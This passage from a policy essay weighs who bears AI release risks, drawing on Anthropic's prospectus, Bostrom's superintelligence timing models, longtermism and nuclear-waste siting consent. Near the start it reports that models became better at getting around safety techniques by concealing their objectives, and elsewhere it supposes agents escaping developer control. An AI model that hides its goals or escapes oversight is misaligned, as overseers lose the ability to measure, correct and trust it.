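Anthropic described some of these dangers in October 2026, in the prospectus it had to file before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company listed "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks" among the possible misuses of its models. It also disclosed that the models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which might reduce its ability to measure how well they are aligned.

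*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of the company's prospectus ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. The length is weak evidence of how likely those risks are, because investors can sue a company that failed to disclose a danger, which gives its lawyers a strong reason to include anything that might happen. This legal risk also makes the warnings harder to dismiss as publicity than those in a chief executive's essay.

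The most useful passage for estimating d is about insurance. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, could cover. Victims would bear any loss that insurers and the company could not pay, a problem Lawfare also describes. At its November valuation, Anthropic could in principle pay for the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei fears from a network of hijacked computers. It could cover no more than a tenth of a $15 trillion loss, and much less if the disaster also destroyed the value of its shares.

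Shareholders who read these warnings could decide whether the expected profits were worth the risk of catastrophe, but people who own no shares face the same risk without any claim on the profits.

### A catastrophe that kills the developers too

Defenders of the companies reasonably reply that developers have the strongest possible reason to be careful about the worst dangers, because an AI that killed everyone would kill the developers and their families too.

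Whether a selfish executive would take more risk than is good for society depends on their share of the gains as well as their share of the harm. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* argues that anyone who risks extinction for private gain will take too much risk, because most of the costs fall on other people. But a small share of the harm is not enough to show this. If everyone gained equally from a release and everyone died when it went wrong, the executive's share of the gains (b) and share of the harm (d) would both be one eight-billionth, and a completely selfish executive would choose the same threshold as society.

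The reply that executives would die too fails because they gain far more than other people do. Oreskovic expected Anthropic's share sale to make many employees and early investors billionaires, particularly the seven founders. Suppose an executive thinks dying would be 200 times as bad as missing out on the gains from a release. An ordinary user, who would get only a slightly better chatbot, thinks dying would be 100,000 times as bad as doing without it. The executive would accept a 0.5% risk of extinction, and the user would accept about 0.001%. Fear of death would keep the executive from taking a 10% risk, but the executive would still accept a risk 500 times as large as the user would. An executive who considers only their own death also ignores what people not yet born would lose.

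Executives can act against their own interests. The ratio b/d measures only how strong an incentive those interests give a developer to depart from society's threshold.

### When delay hands the market to another firm

The executive's fear of death has less effect if someone else would build the system anyway. Suppose a rival is 80% likely to release an equally dangerous model if this company does not. Holding back then reduces the executive's chance of dying by only a fifth as much as it would without the rival, but it still costs the full profit. Dying was assumed to be 200 times as bad as missing the profit, so that weight falls to 40, and the executive's threshold for holding back rises from a 0.5% chance of danger to 2.4%. If the rival is 99% likely to go ahead, the threshold rises to 33%.

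Society's threshold does not rise the way the developer's does. If the rival releases a similar model, people get its benefits as well as its dangers. Holding back therefore prevents less harm but also deprives them of less benefit, and only the developer loses its entire gain.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reach a similar conclusion in a model of companies racing to build AI that can match people at most mental work. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they found that companies may keep racing even when they expect the technology to do more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. In the model, each company also spends relatively more on speed and less on safety as more companies join.

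This could help explain why Amodei keeps building AI even though, according to Nolan, he puts the chance that it destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. He might also think that having a careful company in the lead reduces the danger. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside, since both lead a company to build quickly while asking for regulation. In the model, as in Amodei's argument for coordination, companies can benefit from rules that slow everyone down.

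For commercial losses, Choi and colleagues show that competition can lead companies to release too early even when liability is set at the right level for a single company. In their model, two companies each choose whether to release now or first spend a period on tests that may miss the danger. If only one releases now and its system proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market afterwards. Both may therefore release early, although they would make more money in total by waiting. This race becomes more likely as the advantage of being first grows and as the companies' systems become more alike.

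Companies in the model can also make the opposite mistake. If the tests are poor and the systems are very similar, each company may wait for the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. Companies tend to race when the probability of danger is fairly low and wait when it is higher. These results assume that a company can withdraw a dangerous system before it does further harm, which would not be possible if anyone could download the system's weights or if it had escaped its developer's control.

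Real companies face this pressure. Landymore reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue hardly changed between the end of September and the end of November, and finished 20% below what the company had hoped for. Insiders blamed the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra just before this period may also have contributed, but outsiders cannot separate the two effects. In December, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted its staff to concentrate on short-term revenue. A company in that position has more to lose from its next false alarm.

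Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that a researcher who left Anthropic in September accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". The State of AI names the researcher as Coxon and adds that he considered Anthropic's safety work sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving.

### Which dangers fit the charge

The charge is most convincing for fraud, cyberattacks and other misuse that victims cannot trace to a particular model. Developers bear almost none of that harm, so even 2% of the benefit is enough to make them set the alarm threshold too high. The charge is also convincing for disasters that cause far more damage than a company could pay for. It is partly right for extinction. Developers would die too, but they stand to gain far more than most people and may expect a rival to take the same risk.

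The claim that developers take the gains while others bear the missed dangers is much weaker when the harm falls on customers who understand what they are buying. It may be wrong for small accidents that make headlines, and for a model with large medical benefits that its developer cannot charge for.

Large accidents fall between these cases when investigators can trace them to a company that can pay, for example if an escaped agent shuts down a bank for a week. To find out who bears most of the loss in such accidents, researchers would need to compare what developers and victims each lost in the same incident. The Hugging Face intrusion would be a good first case because OpenAI knows whether it lost contracts or paid compensation, and Hugging Face knows what the clean-up cost.

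Better figures for b would require asking survey respondents what they would accept to lose one model while keeping the others, rather than what they would accept to give up every AI tool. Anthropic's customers faced that choice in practice when the company suspended access to a model in June 2026 after a government directive. Records of how many switched to a rival and how many waited would show how much of the loss fell on users and how much moved from one company to another. Anthropic and its rivals hold those records between them.

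## People who cannot be asked: future generations and people abroad

When Anthropic's customers lost access to a model, they could at least complain or switch to a rival. People not yet born can do neither, and people outside the countries that build frontier AI have little influence over whoever decides. Counting both groups' losses can change the relative costs of false alarms and missed dangers by a factor of hundreds.

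### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on human extinction, looks at the question only from the point of view of existing people. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects a well-behaved superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

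In his simplest model, the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch goes well, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and lives another 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. The average person therefore loses 1,360 years to a false alarm and 40 to a missed danger, so the cost ratio is 0.03. The release threshold is a 97% chance that the launch goes badly.

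That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cost ratio would be 2 and the threshold 33%. Bostrom also considers people who care less about more distant years. If they discount each future year by 3%, his assumptions give a threshold of about 44%, even with the full 1,400 years.

Treating the choice as now or never matters even more. In Bostrom's later models, waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer. In the extreme case, a one-year delay would remove the danger completely. If the system was safe all along, the average person loses about 34 years to the delay, because roughly one person in 40 dies during it and misses the longer life. If the system was dangerous, the average person loses about 1,366 years when it is launched at once, because people could have had the longer life a year later. The cost ratio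 becomes 41 and the threshold 2.4%.

Real safety work would be slower than that. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom calculates that the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years when it starts at 50%. He expects safety work to go fastest just after a superintelligent system exists, when researchers can study it directly, so he favours developing it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He does not present this as a policy recommendation, and he warns that a badly run pause could push the work into secret or military programmes, or become permanent.

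So even someone who counts only living people has good reason to accept a delay that makes AI much safer. Living people would still disagree about how much risk justifies a delay. The table applies Bostrom's method to people with different life expectancies, again assuming that a one-year delay would remove the danger.

| Years left without superintelligence | Cost of the delay if the system is safe | Release threshold |
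|---|---|---|
| 5 | 253 years | 18% |
| 40 | 34 years | 2.4% |
| 60 | 22 years | 1.6% |

Bostrom concludes that old, sick or poor people should generally want an earlier launch, and that a government that prioritized the worst-off would delay less. He also sees a danger in leaving the timing to people who are neither very old nor very sick. They might prefer to wait for decades, and their successors could have the same reason to wait again.

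### Objections to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future people, most of what living people care about, and consent. He thinks the average person would consider you mad if you offered them a life of 1,000 years in exchange for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030. The Australian survey gives him some support, since half the respondents refused a similar gamble for a smaller reward.

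Readers of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised a similar objection. One argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies, without endorsing it overall, and that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on the distant future. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

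The critic is right about that, and living people's concern for humanity's survival belongs in the cost of a missed danger. But in the simplest model, the average person would have to value humanity's survival as much as 1,320 extra years of their own life for the threshold to fall from 97% to 50%.

### Counting people who might live later

Longtermists think that protecting the far future should be a priority now. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) go further and argue that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. They list six scenarios for the number of future lives. The smallest number is 10¹⁴, if humanity stays on Earth for a million years with ten billion lives per century. The largest is 10⁴⁵, if digital minds spread across the Milky Way.

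Even the smallest number amounts to 12,500 future people for each person now alive. If each of them lived for 80 years, extinction would mean the loss of a further million years of life per living person. A one-year delay would still mean the loss of about 34 years, because people born centuries from now would hardly notice it. The cost ratio therefore rises from 41 to about 30,000, and the threshold falls from 2.4% to roughly one in 30,000.

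A permanent ban is different, because if the alarm were false, future people would miss the benefits too. Suppose safe superintelligence would be worth eight extra years to each of them. Giving it up forever would then mean losing about 101,000 years per living person, and the cost ratio would be only about 10.

| Whose losses count | What holding back means | Cost ratio | Release threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
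| Living people | Never launching | 0.03 | 97% |
| Living people | A one-year delay that removes the danger | 41 | 2.4% |
| Living and future people | A one-year delay that removes the danger | 30,000 | 0.003% |
| Living and future people | Never launching | 10 | 9% |

If future people would also have gained 1,320 years each, the ratio in the last row would fall below 1. Concern for future generations is therefore a very strong argument for taking time to make AI safe, but a much weaker one for giving up AI.

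At the 2% discount rate in the 2023 version of Circular A-4, a life saved 500 years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life saved today. An agency that applied that rate to all future years would in effect count only the next few generations.

Some critics accept that future people matter but deny that governments can use these numbers. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that a government that used them would have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and would soon lose voters' support. They add that governments don't need these numbers to justify precautions against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that spending $400 billion on such precautions could bring benefits worth about $8 trillion, counting only the reduced risk to Americans alive today.

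The economist Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion about AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He calculates that if the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%, spending 15.8% of GDP a year to reduce it would be worthwhile. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1%, though in a third of them it was nothing, because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. When Jones also counted a limited number of future people, equal to the present population, the average rose to 18.4%, an increase that voters might accept.

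Other critics question the risk itself. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many longtermists regard AI as the leading threat to humanity's survival this century, so doubts about that threat weaken their wider case. But a sceptic would need to be extremely confident to put the probability below one in 30,000. That threshold is easier to attack, because very large populations dominate the longtermist calculation even when they are improbable, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument may depend on a controversial way of treating very small probabilities.

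### Why future people cannot bargain

The 400 non-users in the earlier vote could have refused the risk or named a price for accepting it. Future people can do neither, and can offer living people nothing in return for more caution. Living people could set money aside for them. At 2% a year, $1 billion would grow to about $7 billion in a century. But any generation in between could spend it, and after an extinction nobody would be left to receive it.

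Derek Parfit's non-identity problem also raises doubt about whether a careless decision wrongs future people at all. If your parents had met a month later, somebody else would have been born instead of you. Releasing a powerful AI system would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so someone born in 2070 into a world damaged by the release would probably never have existed without it. If their life is still worth living, it is hard to say that the release made them worse off. The release would then easily meet even Hansson's demand that a risk work to the advantage of each person exposed to it.

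The problem does not affect children alive today, many of whom will still be living in 2100. It also does not excuse a company that leaves a known flaw unrepaired in 2070, because the people the flaw endangers will exist by then. Some philosophers also hold that an act can wrong people without making them worse off, for example by bringing them into a world where nobody can respect their rights. Parfit himself thought that if the same number of people will live either way, the outcome where they are worse off is worse, even if they are different people.

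The non-identity problem also applies to false alarms. People born after a ban would owe their existence to it, so they could hardly complain about the cures they never had. Anyone who accepts the argument in full should leave future people out of both sides of the cost ratio. Extinction is different because it leaves no future people to be wronged. Longtermists who count the lives extinction would prevent claim that a world without those people is worse, which can be true even if their absence wrongs no one.

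### Who could speak for future generations

Wales has had a future generations commissioner for about ten years. Minnis (2026), in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, explains that the Welsh law of 2015 sets well-being goals and makes public bodies pursue them, while the commissioner and the Auditor General oversee their progress. The commissioner can review a public body's work and make recommendations, but cannot veto its decisions. The body has to respond publicly, but it can decline to follow the recommendations if it has a good reason.

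The best-known case is a motorway planned near Newport. Sophie Howe, then the commissioner, opposed it, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The First Minister cited its cost and environmental effects, so it is unclear how much difference she made. Her successor, Derek Walker, told the BBC that he was "frustrated at progress", and auditors warned of a failure to achieve "system-wide change" (BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*). Mick Antoniw, a former minister, told a parliamentary committee that the law risked becoming a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", according to the Caerphilly Observer. In May 2026 the commissioner's office proposed new ways for the Welsh parliament itself to examine long-term questions, in *Senedd for Future Generations* (2026).

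More powerful commissioners have not always lasted. Israel's could delay a bill by asking for time to study it, but parliament did not replace the first one when his term ended in 2006. Hungary moved its commissioner into a general ombudsman's office in 2012.

Trustees could have more direct power over an AI release than the Welsh commissioner has over a public body. In 2023 Anthropic announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members would own no shares in the company and would elect some of its directors. However, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without its consent.

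Another possibility is to ask ordinary people to act as guardians. In 2015 researchers in the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to plan as if they were living in 2060. Those groups gave more priority to difficult, long-term problems than groups who spoke for themselves did. This is encouraging, but it shows only that people can take a longer view when asked. Nobody can check whether the residents of 2060 would agree with them.

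Constitutions can protect future people without anyone claiming to know what those people will want. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law threatened people's future freedom by leaving too much of the reduction in emissions until after 2030. The complainants, however, were already alive, and many were young. A court could use similar reasoning against an AI release that left a lasting danger, but it would need a threshold to apply, and the constitution probably would not contain one.

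Even if these stand-ins are honest and agree that future people would presumably want to exist and be healthy, they could still choose any of the cost ratios in the table that count future people. They are therefore more useful for making sure that somebody considers future people's losses than for deciding how much weight to give those losses.

### People in other countries

Most of the living people who have no say in AI releases are outside the United States and China, where developers build most frontier AI. They are as exposed to the worst dangers as people in those two countries. Criminals can also use a model against a hospital in any country with an internet connection.

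How much people abroad would gain is much less certain. If superintelligence added 20 years to life, three imaginary people facing Bostrom's choice between launching now and never would have very different thresholds.

| | Years left without superintelligence | Years gained | Cost ratio | Release threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a country that builds AI | 40 | 20 | 2 | 33% |
| Person abroad who gets little of the medicine | 40 | 2 | 20 | 5% |
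| Person in a poorer country who gets all of it | 25 | 20 | 1.25 | 44% |

A government that wanted to speak for people in poorer countries would therefore need to know whether those people would get the new medicines. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but leaves that question out of his paper. A developer could make the outcome in the third row more likely by committing to cheap access before the release.

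National cost-benefit analysis usually leaves foreigners out. Shulman and Thornley's figure of $8 trillion includes only American lives. If the United States valued everyone's life equally, the benefit would be about 24 times as large, and precautions that now look too expensive would be worth paying for. Climate policy provides a precedent. Shulman and Thornley point out that the Biden administration included harm to people abroad when it estimated the cost of carbon emissions, which changed the balance of costs and benefits for important decisions.

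The all-affected principle requires giving people a say, not only counting their losses. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, took part in none of the seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN that it examined. In August 2025 the General Assembly gave them a place to speak by creating a global dialogue open to every member state, along with a scientific panel of 40 experts. But the panel may not prescribe policies, and neither body can stop the release of an AI system. The Security Council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

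A treaty could do more, if the countries that build AI agreed to it. They would have some reason to agree, because other countries could share the cost of precautions. Shulman and Thornley consider a $1 trillion programme that would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. On their conservative figures, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. Countries that contributed could ask for a say in the release threshold in return, though the poorest would have little money to bargain with.

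Häggström goes further and wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. No existing body could give that consent for them. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's, and many of the governments voting there did not win a free election.

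## What the siting of hazardous facilities shows

Governments have often asked a single town to accept a danger for the benefit of a whole country, whereas nobody can ask everyone in the world to agree to an AI release. Laws and Susskind (1991), in *Changing perspectives on the facility siting process*, describe the typical case as a power plant, landfill or prison that a region needs but people living nearby don't want. They call the usual label for these residents, NIMBY (not in my backyard), unfairly pejorative.

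Nuclear waste is the best-documented case. Spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and most experts want to bury it hundreds of metres underground. Millions of people have used the electricity, but only one or two places in each country would take the waste. Several countries have handled this same technical problem with different procedures, so researchers can compare places that could refuse the waste with places that could not. The votes, payments and lawsuits are also public, unlike the release thresholds of AI companies.

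### Yucca Mountain

A 1982 law required the US Department of Energy to find a site for a nuclear waste repository. In 1987 Congress cut the search short by ordering the department to consider only Yucca Mountain, in the Nevada desert about 100 miles from Las Vegas. Nevada, which had no nuclear power stations, objected from the start. Under the law, its governor could veto the site only after the president had recommended it, and Congress could override the veto by a simple majority. The governor vetoed the site in April 2002, and Congress overrode the veto that summer.

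Nevada kept fighting in court, and in 2004 it got the federal safety standard struck down because it covered 10,000 years, whereas the National Academy of Sciences had advised planning for a million. The Obama administration moved to withdraw the licence application in 2010, and the money soon ran out. According to the Washington Examiner's *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste* (2026), research on the site had cost more than $15 billion by 2011, and Congress later turned down three requests from the first Trump administration to revive the project.

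Yucca Mountain is still the only site the law allows. In January 2026 the Department of Energy invited states to volunteer for nuclear "campuses" that could include waste disposal, and it has since signed memoranda with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho. The Nevada Commission on Nuclear Projects (2026) took the invitation as a further admission that Yucca Mountain was not viable. In August Nevada's senators proposed a law to rule the site out permanently (Portuondo, 2026, *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*).

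### The case against burying the waste in Nevada

In *Burying Uncertainty*, Shrader-Frechette (1993) attacked the project while the government was still studying the site. She doubted that anyone could predict the behaviour of rock and water over 10,000 years. At Maxey Flats, a Kentucky dump for less radioactive waste, officials had said that plutonium would take 24,000 years to move half an inch, but it travelled two miles in less than ten. She acknowledged that the geology and storage methods were different in Nevada, but some of the assessment methods were similar.

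She also objected to how the department treated gaps in its knowledge. The department wrote that it could not reach a final conclusion about future changes in climate, but that the evidence did not support a finding that the site was unlikely to qualify. In effect, it presumed the site suitable until someone showed otherwise, which meant choosing to risk a missed danger rather than a false alarm.

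Her other complaint was about consent. About 80% of Nevadans opposed the repository. The law offered host states and tribes up to $20 million a year, but a state that took the money had to give up its veto. Shrader-Frechette compared this to signing a blank cheque. Meanwhile, the nuclear industry was planning a $9 million advertising campaign in Nevada, and one of its leaders expected to charge electricity customers for it. She added that opponents had to pay for their own scientific investigations unless they accepted the deal. This seems overstated, since federal grants paid for much of Nevada's technical review, and the Department of Energy and Nevada helped fund her own research.

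She also argued that future generations would refuse too, because people alive today were refusing a smaller risk. This argument is less convincing. Nevadans could hope that the waste would go somewhere else, but people in the year 3000 will inherit it wherever it is, and nobody knows whether they would prefer it buried or unburied.

Shrader-Frechette wanted the government to keep the waste in monitored storage above ground for about a century, at places that had negotiated terms, and then decide whether to bury it. The United States has stored the waste, but without negotiating terms with the places that hold it. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites in the United States* (2026) counts 80 sites, 26 of which no longer have a working reactor. By September 2025 the government had paid reactor owners $12.2 billion because it had not taken the fuel away. If Yucca Mountain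 would have been safe enough, these are some of the costs of a false alarm, and they fall on taxpayers and on people near the 80 sites, who never agreed to keep the waste indefinitely.

### Towns that could say no

Finland, Sweden and Canada each looked for a community that would agree.

| | Who could refuse | When they decided | What the project offered | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Yucca Mountain) | Nevada's governor, subject to override by Congress | 2002, 15 years after Congress chose the site | Up to $20 million a year in return for the veto | No construction licence and no waste |
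| Finland (Olkiluoto) | Eurajoki's council, with no override | 2000, before the government and parliament approved the site | Property tax revenue and help with local projects | Licensed, awaiting a final inspection |
| Sweden (Forsmark) | Östhammar's council, with an override in narrow circumstances | 2020, before the government's approval | A share of up to 2 billion kronor in local investment | Under construction |
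| Canada (near Ignace) | The township of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation | 2024, before the final choice of site | About C$170 million for Ignace over some 80 years | Chosen, but without a construction licence |

Finland is the furthest ahead. In October 2026 its government licensed Posiva, a company owned by two nuclear operators, to bury up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that the regulator must still inspect the plant and that Posiva has not given a starting date. Sweden broke ground in January 2025, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026).

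In 1993 Shrader-Frechette wrote that no other country was moving towards permanent disposal as quickly as the United States. The countries that took longer to get agreement have since overtaken it.

That doesn't prove that the right to refuse caused the different outcomes. Eurajoki and Östhammar already had nuclear power stations, so many residents worked in the industry and all of them lived near spent fuel. Nevadans had no such jobs, and many remembered the atomic bomb tests in their desert. Ignace is better evidence, because it has no reactor and is hundreds of miles from the nearest one. Volunteer searches can also fail. In England, two boroughs in Cumbria wanted to continue a search in 2013, but the county council voted no and the search there ended.

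The United States has opened a repository near Carlsbad, New Mexico, for waste from its weapons programme. It did so after decades of negotiation with the state, according to The Regulatory Review's *Howard Kunreuther and the Facility Siting Credo* (2024).

### What made the right to refuse worth having

Eurajoki's council voted before the national government had committed itself. By the time Nevada could object, the Department of Energy had spent 15 years on one mountain, and if Congress had upheld the veto, it would have had to start again from nothing. A developer loses less by respecting a local decision when it comes early, and so is more likely to respect it.

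The communities also had access to experts who didn't work for the developer. In Sweden, a fund financed by the nuclear industry paid municipalities, and later environmental groups, to review the plans. Some critics argued that the copper canisters would corrode faster than the waste company expected. In 2018 an environmental court advised the government not to approve the repository without more evidence on this, so Östhammar's councillors knew about the dispute when they voted two years later. In Finland, the regulator and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). The regulator delivered its verdict more than two and a half years after the ministry's original deadline.

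Voters in the Swedish municipalities of Storuman and Malå rejected further work in referendums in 1995 and 1997, and the company left. It could leave because it had other places to study and somewhere safe to keep the fuel in the meantime. In the United States, Congress had removed the alternatives to Yucca Mountain in 1987, so a single refusal threatened the entire programme. Governments are much more likely to override a veto when they have no other site.

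A town's agreement did not replace the national safety standard in any of the three countries. The repository had to satisfy both the regulator and the town, so the town could insist on more caution than the state required but could not accept less. Shrader-Frechette proposed something similar for people who vote for a copper smelter because they need the jobs. This arrangement combines the technocratic and consent accounts. It lets exposed people give more weight to a missed danger without letting a poor town give up safety for little in return.

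### When money lowered support

In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee interviewed 305 people in a part of central Switzerland where the authorities were considering a repository for lower-level radioactive waste. At first, 50.8% said they would accept it in their community. When the economists asked the same people to suppose that parliament would also pay every resident a yearly sum, support fell to 24.6%.

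The interviewers offered payments of about $2,200 to $6,500 a year. They raised the offer to as much as $8,700 for people who refused, but this made almost no difference. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that support also fell from 41.0% to 27.4% in a second survey, of 206 residents.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that many people had agreed out of civic duty, and that the offer of payment made agreeing seem like a sale instead. When they asked whether people had taken a large payment as a sign of great danger, they found little evidence of it. However, the answers were hypothetical, so people gave up no actual money by refusing, and refusing in front of an interviewer may have felt honourable.

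The real votes were less clear. In 1994, after the developer had offered the village of Wolfenschiessen a generous package, about three-fifths of those voting supported the repository, so money did not turn the village against the repository when it came as part of a concrete plan. But it did not persuade the surrounding canton, whose voters blocked the project in 1995 and again in 2002.

Other studies of payments also had conflicting results. Kunreuther and colleagues found around 1990 that offering Nevadans tax rebates of up to $5,000 a year did little to increase support for Yucca Mountain. In a randomised choice experiment, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found that the prospect of a nearby repository made people less willing to accept nuclear power, but that economic incentives reduced this reluctance.

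The timing and form of compensation probably matter more than the amount. Sweden's waste company agreed on a package with both finalist towns before choosing between them, and about three-quarters of the money was to go to the loser, Oskarshamn, because the winner would get the jobs. Neither town could easily see that as a bribe for saying yes. The Swiss surveys are also a warning about the earlier scheme in which 600 users of an AI system pay 400 non-users for the risk, which was based on the assumption that a payment can only make a risk more acceptable. Some of the 400 might accept a small risk as a favour to their neighbours but refuse it once money was involved, however much they were offered.

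### Does a fair process make people accept a bad result?

In 1990 a workshop of people with experience of siting disputes drew up fourteen guidelines for developers, known as the Facility Siting Credo. The guidelines include looking for volunteers, keeping several options open, guaranteeing strict safety standards and leaving the host community better off. Kunreuther, Fitzgerald and Aarts (1993), in *Siting Noxious Facilities*, tested the guidelines by sending a questionnaire to people involved in 29 successful and failed attempts to site waste facilities in the United States and Canada.

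Trust between the developer and the community was important for success, as was the belief that the facility was well designed and met local needs. Participation helped, especially when it encouraged that belief. The researchers called volunteering promising, a weaker finding than its later popularity might suggest. With 29 cases, they could produce only a preliminary ranking. People who answer after a dispute also know how it ended, so residents who won a new fire station may remember trusting the developer more than they did.

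Experiments avoid that problem. In 1990 the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a task and a target to meet. Some students could comment before the experimenter set the target, some could comment only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and some could not comment at all. The first group thought the procedure fairest, but the second thought it fairer than the third did. In a Dutch study of plans to store carbon dioxide underground, Bart Terwel and colleagues found that people trusted decision-makers more, and were more willing to accept their decision, when interest groups had been able to give their views.

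In 2019 the political scientist Peter Esaiasson and colleagues published a large set of experiments on how people react to decisions by authorities. A fair procedure made people more willing to accept a decision, but getting the result they wanted mattered far more. So good consultation will probably win over some undecided people but few committed opponents.

The students who commented too late also show why acceptance is a poor test of legitimacy. An AI company that invited public comments after setting its launch date might earn some goodwill, even though nobody outside the company had influenced the decision. A town council with a veto has influence whether or not its residents like the process.

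### Who counts as the host

Even with a repository, people disagree about who the host is. Wolfenschiessen accepted a repository that its canton then rejected. Officials in Nye County have wanted licensing of the Yucca Mountain site there to continue, while the state of Nevada has fought it. The Congressional Research Service's *Civilian Nuclear Waste Disposal* describes strong opposition from Texas and New Mexico to temporary storage sites that private companies had planned there. In Canada, Eagle Lake First Nation went to court after the 2024 siting decision, arguing that the waste organisation should have treated it as a host too.

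A wider boundary includes more people who would bear some of the risk, such as those along the transport routes, but it also includes people with little at stake and gives each project more opponents. After the second cantonal refusal, the Swiss parliament abolished the cantons' veto and left the final say to the country as a whole. gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* found that most people supported the current proposal, for a site north of Zurich. Even so, 73% of nearby residents thought tensions among the local population were likely, and 53% expected lower property values. These residents would be a small minority of the voters in any national vote.

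### Why a frontier model has no host

Volunteer siting works because only one town has to agree. Suppose a government approaches 20 suitable towns, and each has an independent 10% chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one agrees is 88%. If the facility endangered all 20 towns and all of them had to agree, the chance would be only 12%, even if each were 90% likely to do so. A frontier AI release is like the second case, with billions of people in place of 20 towns, because the danger doesn't stay where people have accepted it.

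A town that refuses a waste repository is protected from it because the facility will be built somewhere else, but a country that bans an AI product is still exposed to people who use it from abroad.

The two decisions also differ in how acceptable the status quo is. One of the Credo's guidelines is to get agreement that the status quo is unacceptable. That is fairly easy with spent fuel, because it already exists and has to go somewhere. An unreleased model can stay on the developer's servers. Someone with an incurable disease might find the status quo unacceptable, but many other people would be content to wait.

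Time is another obstacle. Finland's project has taken more than 40 years, while a frontier model may be out of date within a year. A public process of this kind could not be repeated for every release, so it could only settle something that lasts from one model to the next, such as the cost ratio.

Some lessons from siting still apply to AI despite these differences. An early say matters at least as much for AI, because a developer that has already paid to train a model has a strong reason to release it. Before training starts, people could discuss what level of danger they would accept. The Swedish fund could be copied almost directly, with a levy on developers to pay for experts who answer to the public. Giving people a real alternative would mean offering options besides full release or none, such as a delay or access for a few partners.

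The right to withdraw applies to AI only in part. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, so it could promise in advance to do that if certain harms appeared. The Credo recommends such "contingent agreements". But once anyone could download the model's weights, others could keep running it after the company switched it off. Finland's regulator, by contrast, will see an updated safety case within ten years, while most of the canisters are still above ground.

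The veto itself can't transfer to AI. In siting, a few hundred or a few thousand people could refuse a facility on their own behalf, and that power made the developer take seriously the relative costs they assigned to false alarms and missed dangers. The people exposed to a frontier model can have a share in a collective decision, which is much less power than a veto.

### Data centres

AI does have host communities in one sense. People who live near the data centres where companies train and run their models put up with noise, demand for water and pressure on electricity prices, while users everywhere benefit. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI powered its data centre with gas turbines near neighbourhoods where the air was already polluted. Local opposition has become a serious obstacle to building data centres. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks this opposition, counted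 $98 billion of American projects that opponents helped block or delay in the second quarter of 2025.

Many of these disputes have repeated the mistakes made at Yucca Mountain. In Tucson, Arizona, officials had signed confidentiality agreements about a large project, and residents learned of it late. In August 2025, the city council unanimously rejected annexation, which would have given the site city water. The developer redesigned the cooling system and continued the project outside the city limits. In Caledonia, Wisconsin, by contrast, Microsoft dropped its proposed site in October 2025 after residents objected, and said it would look for another nearby.

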